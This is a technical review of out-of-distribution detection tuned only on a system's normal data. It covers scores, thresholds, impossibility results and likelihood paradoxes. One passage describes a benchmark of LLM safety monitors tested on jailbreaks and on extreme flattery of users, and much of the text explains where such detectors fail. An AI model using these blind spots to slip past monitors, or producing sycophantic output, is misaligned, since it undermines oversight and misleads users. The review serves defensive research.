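# Out-of-distribution detection when the detector has seen only a system's own data

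## What is an out-of-distribution detector, and what does it mean to calibrate one on a system's own data?

An out-of-distribution detector is a program that checks whether an input resembles the data used to develop a machine-learning system, and flags the input if it does not. Data from the same source as the data used to build or tune the detector are in-distribution (ID), and data from any other source are out-of-distribution (OOD). Detectors are useful because most trained models return an answer for any input. For example, a network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs will return one of those two labels even for a photograph of an aeroplane. With a detector, a self-driving car can hand control to the driver in a scene unlike its training data, and the operator of a chatbot can hold back a strange conversation for review.

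Developers usually have plenty of normal data and few examples of what will go wrong. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) explains that labelled anomalies are often unavailable, and that those available rarely cover every kind of anomaly. Developers therefore commonly model the normal data and treat a large departure from the model as suspicious. They use the same normal data to choose a threshold for how large a departure should raise a flag. The threshold determines how often the detector gives false alarms, but how often it misses something new also depends on inputs that nobody has collected yet.

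### From one-class classification to the softmax baseline

Ruff and colleagues trace formal definitions of "discordant observations" to the nineteenth century. In the 1990s, engineers who monitored helicopter gearboxes, motors and nuclear plants had many readings from healthy machines but very few from failing ones, so they trained classifiers on the healthy class alone. This approach became known as one-class classification in 1996. One version finds the smallest sphere that holds the normal examples and flags anything outside it. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) traces the newer field to two related areas: novelty detection, and open set recognition, in which a classifier must identify known classes and reject unknown ones. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the phrase "out-of-distribution detection"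 comes from Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Their method needs no extra training. It uses the classifier's last step, the softmax, which turns raw outputs (logits) into one probability per class. If the largest probability is low, the method treats this as a sign that the classifier has made a mistake or that the input is out-of-distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel also created benchmarks by pairing existing datasets, treating one as normal and the other as out-of-distribution.

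### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Nearly every detector since then has had two parts: a score S(x), which is higher for stranger inputs x, and a threshold λ. The detector flags x if S(x) ≥ λ and otherwise lets it pass. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark for image classifiers, states the task in this form.

The softmax baseline's score is the negative of the largest class probability. The Mahalanobis distance is computed from features, the numbers a neural network uses internally to represent an input. If the ID features have centre μ and covariance matrix Σ (which records how far they spread in each direction), an input with features z gets the score √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)). This is the distance of z from the centre, measured in units of the spread in each direction. For text, the usual score is perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under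 a language model. It is the exponential of the average negative log probability that the model assigned to each successive word or word-piece.

Once the threshold is set, two rates describe the detector. The false positive rate is the share of normal inputs that it wrongly flags. Recall is the share of the inputs it should flag that it does flag. Lowering λ raises both. Which inputs a detector should flag depends on its job. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) combines an OOD detector with a guard model, a classifier trained to label conversations with a language model as safe or unsafe. Its tests include 500 harmless conversations machine-translated into Swahili. Flagging one of these is correct if the job is to find unfamiliar inputs, but a false positive if the job is to find unsafe ones.

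Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that accuracy is a poor summary of a detector's performance because one class can vastly outnumber the other. If one input in a thousand is novel, a detector that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. They instead report AUROC, which needs no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores as stranger than a random ID input, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The softmax baseline still compares well by this measure. *RankOOD* (2025) lists an average AUROC of 0.839 for it on three image benchmarks where the novel images resemble the normal ones, against 0.842 for a 2021 refinement of the Mahalanobis distance.

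FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as normal at the one threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs. It can be high even when the AUROC is good. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on crops from another collection, Tiny ImageNet. The softmax baseline reached an AUROC of 0.953 but still accepted 34.7% of the Tiny ImageNet crops at that threshold.

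Papers use the name FPR@95 for two different measures. Liang and colleagues count ID inputs as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR@95 is the share of ID inputs the detector flags when it flags 95% of OOD inputs. The two figures can differ a good deal for the same detector.

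### New content, new conditions

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways inputs can differ from the training data. In semantic shift, inputs belong to classes absent from the training labels, like the aeroplane among the cats and dogs. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the conditions change, as when a sketch replaces a photograph. If X is the input and Y is the label, covariate shift changes only the distribution P(X), while semantic shift changes both P(Y) and P(X).

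Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag an input when only the conditions have changed. Zhang and colleagues count a blurred picture of a dog as in-distribution because it still shows a dog, so they treat a flag on it as an error. Yang and colleagues agree for most image classifiers, but not for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a model should perhaps answer only for inputs just like its training data. The kind of change also affects which score works better. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compared two families of methods on 14 pairs of English datasets. Scores based on the probability of the text did better when background features such as style had changed, while scores based on a classifier's confidence did better when the meaning had changed.

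A rare input can still belong to the distribution, and many of a detector's false alarms are inputs of this kind. Ruff and colleagues give the example of a distribution of cats, in which a LaPerm, a rare breed, is an unusual member, whereas a dog comes from a different distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, likewise warn that an input from a sparse region of the training distribution need not indicate a shift.

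Researchers also grade novel inputs by distance. Near OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, and far OOD inputs are clearly different. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues count other photographs of objects, such as bottles and apples, as near, and handwritten digits, house numbers and textures as far. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of their benchmark, defined near OOD data as differing from the ID data only in content, and far OOD data as differing in style as well. For ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection with a thousand classes, content gives no clear dividing line, so Zhang and colleagues sort the datasets by how well existing detectors perform on them. This makes near OOD the harder group by definition. When datasets are sorted by content, near OOD inputs are not always harder to detect. The softmax baseline has an AUROC of 0.880 on near and 0.907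 on far OOD images when CIFAR-10 is the normal data, but 0.803 on near and 0.778 on far when the normal data are CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes.

### Training data, traffic and generated text

"The system's own distribution" can mean the system's training data, its normal traffic, or the text it generates. A threshold that suits one may not suit the others.

Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast body of text, then post-train it on a smaller set that teaches it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Feng and colleagues use a deliberately restricted post-training set as their ID data. They concede that not all of their "novel" failures are novel relative to the pretraining text, but argue that a guard model learns what is benign or harmful from post-training. Their choice is reasonable, but it means that "out-of-distribution" is relative to one chosen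 dataset, not to everything the model was trained on.

Normal traffic, meaning whatever arrives in ordinary use, changes over time. Ruff and colleagues mention changes in lighting and differences between manufacturers' recording devices, either of which can cause a detector fitted on older data to score harmless inputs as unusual. Traffic logs also contain any odd or hostile inputs that got through unnoticed, and a developer who tunes a detector on those logs counts them as normal.

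The model generates text by sampling one word-piece at a time from its own probabilities. A perplexity threshold set on such samples therefore controls how often the detector flags the model's own text. Users' messages are not sampled from the model, and their perplexities can be quite different even when nothing is wrong with them.

In practice the categories mix. The ID conversations in Feng and colleagues' benchmark pair prompts from a public dataset with responses written by a language model. Of the benchmark's seven sets of failures, four contain unfamiliar prompts, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). The other three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar responses, such as extreme flattery of the user's beliefs. A detector that read only the prompts would have no evidence of the failures in those three sets.

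### Setting a threshold is not the same as honest probabilities

To calibrate a detector on normal data, a developer holds some normal examples out of training as a calibration set, scores them, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold so that the desired share falls above it. Feng and colleagues describe a threshold that flags 1% of safe in-distribution conversations. Their benchmark has 2,160 such conversations for testing, so about 22 of them are flagged. Statistical methods can precisely describe how well such a rate carries over to future normal inputs.

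"Calibration" has an older meaning in machine learning. A classifier is calibrated in this sense if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. This concerns only ID data, as Yang and colleagues observe, and it does not make the classifier a detector. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (Hebbalaguppe, Shastry and colleagues, 2026) describes a tumour classifier whose "malignant" verdicts are right 70% of the time and whose "benign" verdicts are right 80% of the time. If every "malignant" verdict gets a confidence of 0.7 and every "benign" verdict gets 0.8, the classifier is calibrated. But a correct "malignant" verdict then gets the same confidence as a mistaken one, and a photograph of a teapot would also get 0.7 or 0.8.

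Conversely, poorly calibrated probabilities can still be useful as detection scores. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which assigned its chosen digit a probability of 91% on average. That is far too high for images that contain no digit, but the score still achieved an AUROC of 0.90 because real digits tended to get even higher probabilities. ODIN, a method from Liang and colleagues, gives up calibrated probabilities to improve detection. It divides the logits by a constant as large as 1,000 before the softmax, which makes the class probabilities almost equal, and nudges each image slightly in the direction that raises its top probability. Together, these changes cut FPR@95 from 34.7% to 4.3% in the Tiny ImageNet test.

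Liang and colleagues chose ODIN's settings using 1,000 held-out images from each foreign dataset, so that result did not come from normal data alone, though they found that the choice of foreign images mattered little. Zhang and colleagues' later benchmark uses foreign images from different categories for tuning and testing. There, ODIN has an AUROC of 0.829 on near OOD images for CIFAR-10, below the plain baseline's 0.880. The benchmark also uses different networks and test images than Liang and colleagues did, so the tuning may explain only part of the drop.

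### A worked example

Suppose a detector's scores on normal inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of normal inputs. If scores on novel inputs follow a bell curve with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the threshold is only 0.33 standard deviations above their mean, and the detector flags 37% of them. If those scores instead have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, the threshold is 2.33 / 0.5 = 4.66 standard deviations above their mean, and the detector flags about two in a million novel inputs.

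| | Novel scores: mean 2, spread 1 | Novel scores: mean 0, spread 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate at threshold 2.33 | 1% | 1% |
| Recall at threshold 2.33 | 37% | about 2 in a million |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.5 |
| FPR@95 (novel inputs accepted when 95% of normal inputs pass) | 36% | 99.95% |
| Normal inputs flagged at 95% recall | 36% | 79% |

Only the first row of figures follows from the normal data. The calibration set is a sample from the same bell curve in both columns, so the developer cannot use it to determine which column applies. Collecting more data would not help, because ten million scores would yield the same threshold as ten thousand, apart from sampling error. Impossibility theorems state this difficulty in general form. In the narrow case, a better rule on the same score would not help much either. The novel scores there are most over-represented at the centre, where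 they are twice as dense as the normal ones, so the best possible rule with a 1% false positive rate would flag the most ordinary scores and catch about 2% of the novel inputs.

The narrow case also occurs with real images. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a model that assigns a probability density to any image, on CIFAR-10 and then gave it photographs of house numbers. The house numbers averaged 2.39 bits per dimension and CIFAR-10 images held out of training averaged 3.46, where fewer bits mean a more probable image. A detector that flags improbable images would therefore do worse than guessing. Nalisnick and colleagues trace this to the pixel values, which have roughly the same mean in both datasets but a smaller variance in the house numbers, so that the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 data. When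 they trained Glow on house numbers instead, it did not rate the CIFAR-10 images as more probable, so whether the method works can depend on which dataset is treated as normal.

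## What can normal data alone reveal about novel inputs?

The best possible detector depends on where novel inputs fall as well as on where normal ones do. Let p(x | ID) be the probability density of normal inputs at x, meaning the probability per unit of volume in the space of possible inputs, and let p(x | OOD) be the density of novel inputs. If a share π of incoming inputs is novel, Bayes' rule gives the odds that a particular input x is novel:

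P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [π / (1 − π)] × [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)]

The factor containing π is the same for every input, so a detector can rank inputs from least to most suspicious using only the likelihood ratio, p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID).

For any chosen false positive rate, flagging the inputs with the highest likelihood ratios gives the highest possible recall, as Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933. Flagging a tiny region of volume dx around x adds p(x | ID) dx to the false positive rate and p(x | OOD) dx to recall, so the likelihood ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) is the recall gained per unit of false positive rate. A developer who can tolerate a false positive rate of 1% therefore gets the most recall by flagging the regions with the highest ratios until the false positive rate reaches 1%.

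A calibration set contains information only about the denominator, p(x | ID). Even if a developer had enough normal data to know p(x | ID) exactly, p(x | OOD) could be almost anything. *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021) proves that no method can guarantee results better than chance without assumptions about which OOD distributions are relevant. For example, if any detector has a false positive rate of 1%, and novel inputs have exactly the same distribution as the normal inputs it accepts, its recall is zero. Nobody would try to detect that distribution, since it is the normal one with 1% removed, but ruling it out is already an assumption about p(x | OOD).

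### The guess behind flagging improbable inputs

Many detectors flag inputs that have a low density under a model of the normal data, but a target false positive rate does not by itself justify that choice. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, point out that a distribution can be divided in infinitely many ways so that 95% of it counts as normal. If scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a developer could flag scores more than 1.96 from the centre, scores above 1.645, or scores within 0.063 of the centre. Each rule flags 5% of normal inputs, so a calibration set gives no reason to prefer one of them.

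The low-density rule is the best one if novel inputs are spread evenly over the whole input space. Then p(x | OOD) is a constant u, the likelihood ratio is u / p(x | ID), and the ratio is high exactly where p(x | ID) is low. Le Lan and Dinh credit this interpretation to Christopher Bishop, an early advocate of density thresholds for neural networks. For 32 × 32 colour photographs, inputs drawn evenly from all possible images look like the static on an untuned television. A density threshold is therefore the ideal detector of static, but it detects other novel inputs only if they fall where p(x | ID) is low.

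A wrong guess about novel inputs can reduce recall a little or almost to zero. In the first case of the earlier worked example, where novel scores have mean 2, the likelihood ratio rises with x, so the one-sided threshold of 2.33 is the best rule with a 1% false positive rate. Its recall is 37%. The low-density rule splits its 1% between the two tails, so its upper threshold is 2.58 and its recall is 28%. In the example's narrow case, the low-density rule flags almost no novel inputs.

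Developers can replace the even spread with a more realistic background. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (2026) describes methods that also train a background model and score each input by the ratio of the two models' likelihoods. Le Lan and Dinh mention other choices of background, such as the normal distribution blurred with noise, the distribution implied by a file compressor, or a broader collection that includes the normal data. Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled method and not a mere fix, which agrees with the derivation above. Le Lan and Dinh stress that the background is still a guess about novel inputs, but the developer has to state that guess explicitly.

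### When detection is learnable

Learning theorists ask for which collections of distributions an algorithm that sees only normal examples can find a nearly optimal detector. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the question as follows. A domain is a pair of distributions, one ID and one OOD. For a detector h, R_in(h) is the expected loss on normal inputs and R_out(h) the expected loss on novel ones. If the detector only accepts or flags, these can be the false positive rate and one minus the recall. When a share α of inputs is novel, the total risk is

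R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

An algorithm A receives a sample S of n normal examples and picks a detector from a set H. Detection is learnable for a collection of domains if, for every domain in it and every α,

E[R_α(A(S)) − inf R_α(h)] ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) → 0 as n grows

Here "inf" is the lowest risk that detectors in H can reach or approach. The condition must hold "for every domain", so one algorithm must work for all of the novel distributions in the collection without an example from any of them.

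In ordinary classification, a limit on the flexibility of H is enough to make learning possible whatever the distribution. The usual measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the classifiers in H can label in every possible way. Fang and colleagues show that OOD detection has no such general guarantee. They start from a condition that any learnable domain must satisfy:

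inf R_α(h) = (1 − α) inf R_in(h) + α inf R_out(h)

A single detector must do about as well on normal inputs as the best detector for normal inputs alone, and likewise for novel inputs. This condition is necessary because normal examples carry no information about α, so the algorithm cannot adjust the trade-off between the two kinds of error.

This condition fails when the distributions overlap. A detector that accepts everything has R_in = 0, and one that flags everything has R_out = 0, so the right-hand side is zero if H contains both. The left-hand side can't be zero if some inputs could come from either source. For example, with the bell curves at 0 and 2 and equal numbers of normal and novel inputs, the best threshold is 1, which still misclassifies 16% of inputs. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable over the collection of all domains for any H that can divide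 inputs into accepted and flagged in more than one way. They prove a similar result for AUROC.

Detection can fail even when no input could come from both sources. Fang and colleagues prove this for the collection of all domains without such overlap, provided that H has a finite VC dimension, can flag any individual point, and contains detectors that accept an unlimited number of points. Fixed-size neural networks commonly meet these conditions. For AUROC, learning fails once there are at least (28d + 14) log(14d + 7) possible inputs, where d is the VC dimension of the comparisons that the scores can make. With d = 10 and natural logarithms, this threshold is only about 1,500.

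Fang and colleagues also find conditions under which detection is learnable, and nearly all of them limit what novel inputs can be like:

- If the collection contains only finitely many ID distributions (and the input space is bounded), detection is learnable exactly when each of them has a single detector that is nearly optimal for every OOD distribution that might accompany it.
- Detection is also learnable if an equal mixture of normal and novel inputs has a density between 1/b and b throughout a fixed reference region, as long as H is not too flexible and contains a perfect detector for every domain. Any part of the region without normal inputs must then contain novel ones, so a gap in the normal data becomes informative.
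- If the number of possible inputs is finite, a large enough neural network can learn detection for all domains without overlap.

Although digital images are finite in number, a guarantee that rests on the last condition has no practical value for them. There are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, and the guarantee holds only as the sample grows towards such a number.

For far OOD inputs, Fang and colleagues show that a detector based on the distance to the nearest training examples succeeds given enough training data, provided that every novel input lies more than a distance τ from every normal one and the input space is closed and bounded. In near OOD tasks, novel and normal inputs may overlap, in which case the impossibility results apply. Fang and colleagues leave open when near OOD tasks are feasible.

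### Allowing the number of examples to vary

These results look more pessimistic than the benchmarks, where detectors often do reasonably well. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) traces part of the difference to the definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues require uniform learnability, meaning that the number of examples needed for a given accuracy must be the same for every domain in the collection. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider non-uniform learnability, in which the algorithm may keep drawing normal examples until it has enough, so a complicated distribution can take more examples than a simple one. They also fix the share α in advance, and remark that detection can then be learnable even for some overlapping distributions.

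The relaxation does not help when the only assumption is that the distributions do not overlap. Suppose there are a million possible codes. Normal traffic uses all but one of them equally often, and novel inputs always use the missing one. After 1,000 normal examples, at least 999,000 codes remain unseen, and nothing distinguishes the missing one from the rest. A detector that flags a fraction f of the unseen codes catches the novel input with probability f, but it also flags about the same fraction of normal traffic, which is no better than guessing. The developer could in principle wait until all the other codes had appeared, but a continuous range always has unseen values. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection then fails even non-uniformly, and even if the algorithm can choose any detector. Their proof also provides a counterexample, with a VC dimension of 1, to a conjecture by Fang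 and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever H contains a perfect detector for each domain and has a finite VC dimension.

Stronger assumptions change the picture:

| Assumption | Number of examples may vary | Same number for every domain |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| Novel inputs lie more than a known distance τ away | Learnable | Learnable if the normal region has a known maximum size |
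| No overlap, and either density is smooth to a known degree | Learnable | Learnable if the normal region has a known maximum size |
| No overlap, and normal inputs occupy a convex region (two or more dimensions) | Not learnable | Not learnable |
| As above, and the normal distribution has a density | Learnable | Not learnable |

For far OOD inputs, the algorithm puts a ball of radius τ around each normal example and accepts only inputs inside the balls. By assumption no ball contains a novel input, so the algorithm flags every novel input from the start, and its false positive rate falls as more examples fill the normal region. Fresh normal data can be used to estimate that rate and decide when to stop adding examples.

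Smoothness makes some near OOD detection possible as well. Garov and Chaudhuri use Hölder continuity, which limits how sharply a density can change: |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ C |x − y|^γ for known constants C and γ. If the normal density satisfies this condition and the normal and novel distributions do not overlap, the normal density must fall towards zero near any novel input. An algorithm can then estimate the normal density and accept only inputs in regions where it is high enough. This justifies flagging improbable inputs without assuming that novel inputs are spread evenly.

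In the convex case, the algorithm accepts everything inside the smallest convex shape that contains the examples. This fails if nearly all the normal data lie exactly on the edge of a disc, because a polygon through finitely many of those points misses almost all of the edge.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data have helpful properties of this kind. That is plausible, but their algorithms need the constants beforehand, and τ cannot be estimated from normal data because it is a distance to inputs that nobody has seen. The number of examples needed is also an obstacle for images, since balls of a modest radius cover very little of a space with thousands of dimensions.

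### Why foreign images can seem more probable

The low-density rule seemed ready for use once neural networks could estimate the density of images, so it was a surprise when Glow assigned a higher density to house numbers than to the photographs it was trained on. Nalisnick and colleagues found the same pattern in a Glow model trained on pictures of clothing, which gave unseen clothing an average of 2.96 bits per dimension and handwritten digits 1.83, where fewer bits mean a higher density. They saw similar behaviour in PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and in the variational autoencoder, which compresses an image into a short code and reconstructs it. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, images of one flat colour had the highest density of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

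Longer training did not remove the gap, and neither did averaging five separately trained models. Nalisnick and colleagues support their explanation, the smaller variance of the house numbers, by approximating the model's log density with a quadratic curve around the mean image. If two datasets have the same mean, the difference between their average log densities is roughly

½ Tr[∇² log p(x₀) (Σ_OOD − Σ_ID)]

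where x₀ is the mean, ∇² log p describes the curvature of the log density there, Tr sums the diagonal entries of a matrix, and each Σ is a covariance matrix. For a simplified version of Glow the curvature is always negative, so the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher density. With the measured pixel variances, the expression favours the house numbers for every possible setting of the model's parameters. Nalisnick and colleagues also raised the density of both datasets simply by moving the pixel values towards grey. The quadratic is a crude approximation, as they say, but it correctly predicts which datasets a model will favour.

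The same thing can happen with a perfect model. Let p be the true density of normal inputs and q that of novel ones. The average of log p is −H(p) on normal inputs and −H(q) − KL(q‖p) on novel inputs. H is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q departs from p. Novel inputs therefore have the higher average log density whenever

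KL(q‖p) < H(p) − H(q)

Novel inputs may differ from the normal data, provided they vary sufficiently less than it does. In the narrow case of the worked example, the left side is 0.32 and the right side is 0.69. *Resultant* (2024) cites an analysis of this kind, but still calls the fundamental reasons for the failure unresolved.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame the models' errors in estimating density. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the distributions of photographs and house numbers overlap. If no house number could come from the distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, a perfect model of those photographs would give house numbers a density of zero, and any higher density would be an estimation error. Le Lan and Dinh doubt that the distributions are fully separate, because even slight random noise in the pixels gives every image some positive density under both. Both sides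 may be partly right about real models, which are certainly imperfect, but better estimation would solve the problem only if the distributions can be assumed not to overlap.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh's main argument is that density depends on how a developer chooses to describe an input. Suppose normal inputs are squares whose sides vary evenly between 0 and 1. Described by side length, all of them have a density of 1. Described by area, a square with side 0.1 has a density of 5 and one with side 0.9 has a density of 0.56. The squares are the same and so are their probabilities, but a low-density rule now treats large squares as suspicious. The general formula, for a reversible change of description f, is

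p_new(f(x)) = p(x) / |det ∂f/∂x|

where the determinant measures how much f stretches the space around x. Stretching lowers the density and squeezing raises it.

Le Lan and Dinh show that practically any distribution has a reversible description in which the data fill a cube evenly, so that every input has the same density. Another description, which needs to stretch only one coordinate, gives each input any positive density the developer chooses, as long as the chosen values stay above some minimum. Fixing the overall shape of the distribution does not help, because in two or more dimensions a developer can exchange the densities of any two points while leaving the distribution as a whole unchanged. Some methods learn features that follow a standard bell curve and flag inputs whose features are far from its centre. Because densities can be exchanged in this way, the bell curve alone does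 not determine which inputs end up far from the centre.

Le Lan and Dinh point out that coordinates can mislead a detector even if nobody chose them to, because pixel values already depend on choices about sensors, processing and image size that had nothing to do with anomalies. In an image they construct, nearly all the pixels are one of many shades of near-black, about one in a thousand is white, and one in ten thousand is a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels. But the near-black pixels are spread over a volume of colours a thousand times larger, so white has the same density as any given shade of near-black, and the low-density rule flags only the dark grey. They note that dividing text into words or word-pieces is also arbitrary, so the problem applies at least partly to perplexity.

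The likelihood ratio does escape it. A change of description divides p(x | OOD) and p(x | ID) by the same determinant, which cancels.

### Typicality and its limits

Another response is to flag inputs whose density is unusually high as well as those where it is unusually low. In a space of many dimensions, the densest point can be one that almost never occurs. For example, a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, is densest at its centre, yet nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √3,072 ≈ 55 from it, because vastly more of the space lies at that distance than near the centre.

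Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, built a test on this idea. They take a batch of M inputs, calculate the average of −log p(x), and compare it with the model's entropy H, which is the average to expect from normal inputs. The test flags the batch if

|(1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H| > ε

The threshold ε was set by drawing many batches from normal data held out of training. The test worked well on house numbers, the case that had caused the trouble. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false positive rate of about 1%, it flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten. It did less well with Glow trained on ImageNet, flagging only 2% of batches of two CIFAR-10 images and 74% of batches of 25. Larger batches give the test more evidence, but they help only if unusual inputs arrive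 together. One strange input among many ordinary ones is harder to detect.

The test cannot detect novel inputs whose average log density matches that of the normal data. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches, even when each contained 150 images. With Glow trained on celebrity photographs, the CIFAR images matched the expected average more closely than unseen celebrity photographs did, so no setting of ε could have separated them reliably. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) similarly criticizes all corrections to likelihood, including ratios, typicality and adjustments for image complexity, for reducing everything the model has calculated to one or a few numbers.

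Li and colleagues object that "typical" needs a definition too. The bell curve example uses distance from the centre to measure typicality, but a developer could instead use the average of a point's coordinates, which is close to 0 for nearly all samples. The centre then looks typical. A point whose 3,072 coordinates all equal 1 is at exactly the typical distance, but its average is about 55 standard deviations too high. Using log density as the measure makes the result depend on the choice of coordinates again. Le Lan and Dinh make the same point with their evenly filled cube, where every batch passes the typicality test.

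*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) takes a model that turns noise into images, runs it backwards on each input, and tests whether the result looks like ordinary noise. This method uses more of the model's information than a single likelihood does, but the developer still has to decide which departures from ordinary noise to test for.

### Better density models, worse detectors

If the low-density rule were the right one, a model that fitted the normal data more closely should detect novelty better. Li and colleagues tested this in several settings, beginning with the two equally wide bell curves from earlier, centred at 0 for normal inputs and at 2 for novel ones. The model of the normal data is also a bell curve with standard deviation 1, and the developer may choose its centre μ. An exact calculation gives these results for a detector that flags low density:

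| Model's centre μ | Misfit to the normal data (KL divergence) | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.5 | 0.921 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.919 |
| 0 (the true value) | 0 | 0.855 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.145 |

As Li and colleagues point out, the best centre for detection is infinitely far to the left, where the model fits the normal data infinitely badly. Such a model's density falls steadily from left to right across all the data, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio. The rows for −1 and 1 are more worrying for a developer, because the two models fit the normal data equally badly, yet one is close to the best possible detector and the other does no better than chance.

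The next experiment used features from ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. Li and colleagues modelled the features as a mixture of bell curves, one for each of the thousand classes, which is the model behind the usual Mahalanobis detector. The novel images came from ImageNet-OOD, a set of pictures from a larger version of ImageNet that show none of the thousand classes. Li and colleagues gradually replaced the measured covariance matrix with the identity matrix, which treats every direction in feature space alike. The model fitted the normal data less and less well, but its AUROC rose at every step. The identity matrix happened to suit these novel images, though that does not make it a better choice in general. Li and colleagues could see that it suited them only because they had the images to test on.

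Results with models of whole images were less regular. Li and colleagues trained several sizes of RealNVP, a relative of Glow, on photographs of celebrities and used CIFAR-10 as the novel data. AUROC rose as the fit improved up to a certain point, then fell as the fit improved further.

They also tried the Diffusion Transformer, an image generator trained on ImageNet to remove noise from pictures. Their detector scored each image by the size of the model's errors when removing noise from it. The detector did fairly well on photographs of plants and animals from the iNaturalist collection but failed badly on close-up pictures of textures, which the model could often restore accurately although it had never trained on them. A generator that has learned how edges and surfaces usually look can apply this to pictures of things it has never seen, so its reconstruction errors give a detector little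 evidence that an image is unfamiliar.

Li and colleagues suggest modelling only the attributes that separate normal from novel inputs. They give the example of a collection with as many dogs as cats, in which the dogs belong to 1,000 breeds and the cats to 10. A model that captures the frequency of each breed makes a typical dog look 100 times as unusual as a typical cat. The model should ignore breed and keep only the two species if it is meant to detect other animals, but not if it is meant to detect new breeds. The normal data are the same in both cases, so whoever decides what counts as novel has to choose which attributes to model.

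## Why does a trained classifier accept inputs unlike its training data?

Training a classifier already selects which attributes of an input to keep. The classifier's features omit much of the pixel detail that caused errors in density models such as Glow, and retain what helps tell the normal classes apart. Many image detectors therefore score the outputs or features of a classifier trained for another purpose. But because training selects features for separating the normal classes from one another, they may not distinguish those classes from anything else.

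### What the scores measure

If a classifier produces a logit f_k(x) for each of K classes, the softmax probability of class k is

p_k(x) = exp f_k(x) / [exp f_1(x) + … + exp f_K(x)]

Three common scores, written so that a higher number means a stranger input, are:

- Maximum softmax probability: S(x) = −max_k p_k(x)
- Energy: S(x) = −log [exp f_1(x) + … + exp f_K(x)]
- Mahalanobis distance: S(x) = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

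This version of the Mahalanobis distance uses the features z just before the logits, a separate centre μ_k for each class, and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. An input counts as strange only if it is far from every class centre. Leaving out the square root does not change the ranking of inputs.

Li and colleagues argue that such scores do not measure whether an input comes from a different distribution. A low maximum probability means that the classifier has spread its probability over several of its own classes. A large Mahalanobis distance means that the features are unlike those of the training images. Energy measures the overall size of the logits. Logits of (2, 0) and (12, 10) both give a top probability of 0.88, but their energies are −2.1 and −12.1, so the input with the smaller logits counts as more unusual. Energy is low whenever any class has a large logit, even if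 the input belongs to none of the classes.

### Confidence far from the data

An early explanation of overconfidence came from the geometry of the networks. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number α, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. The logits there are

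f(αx) = αVx + a

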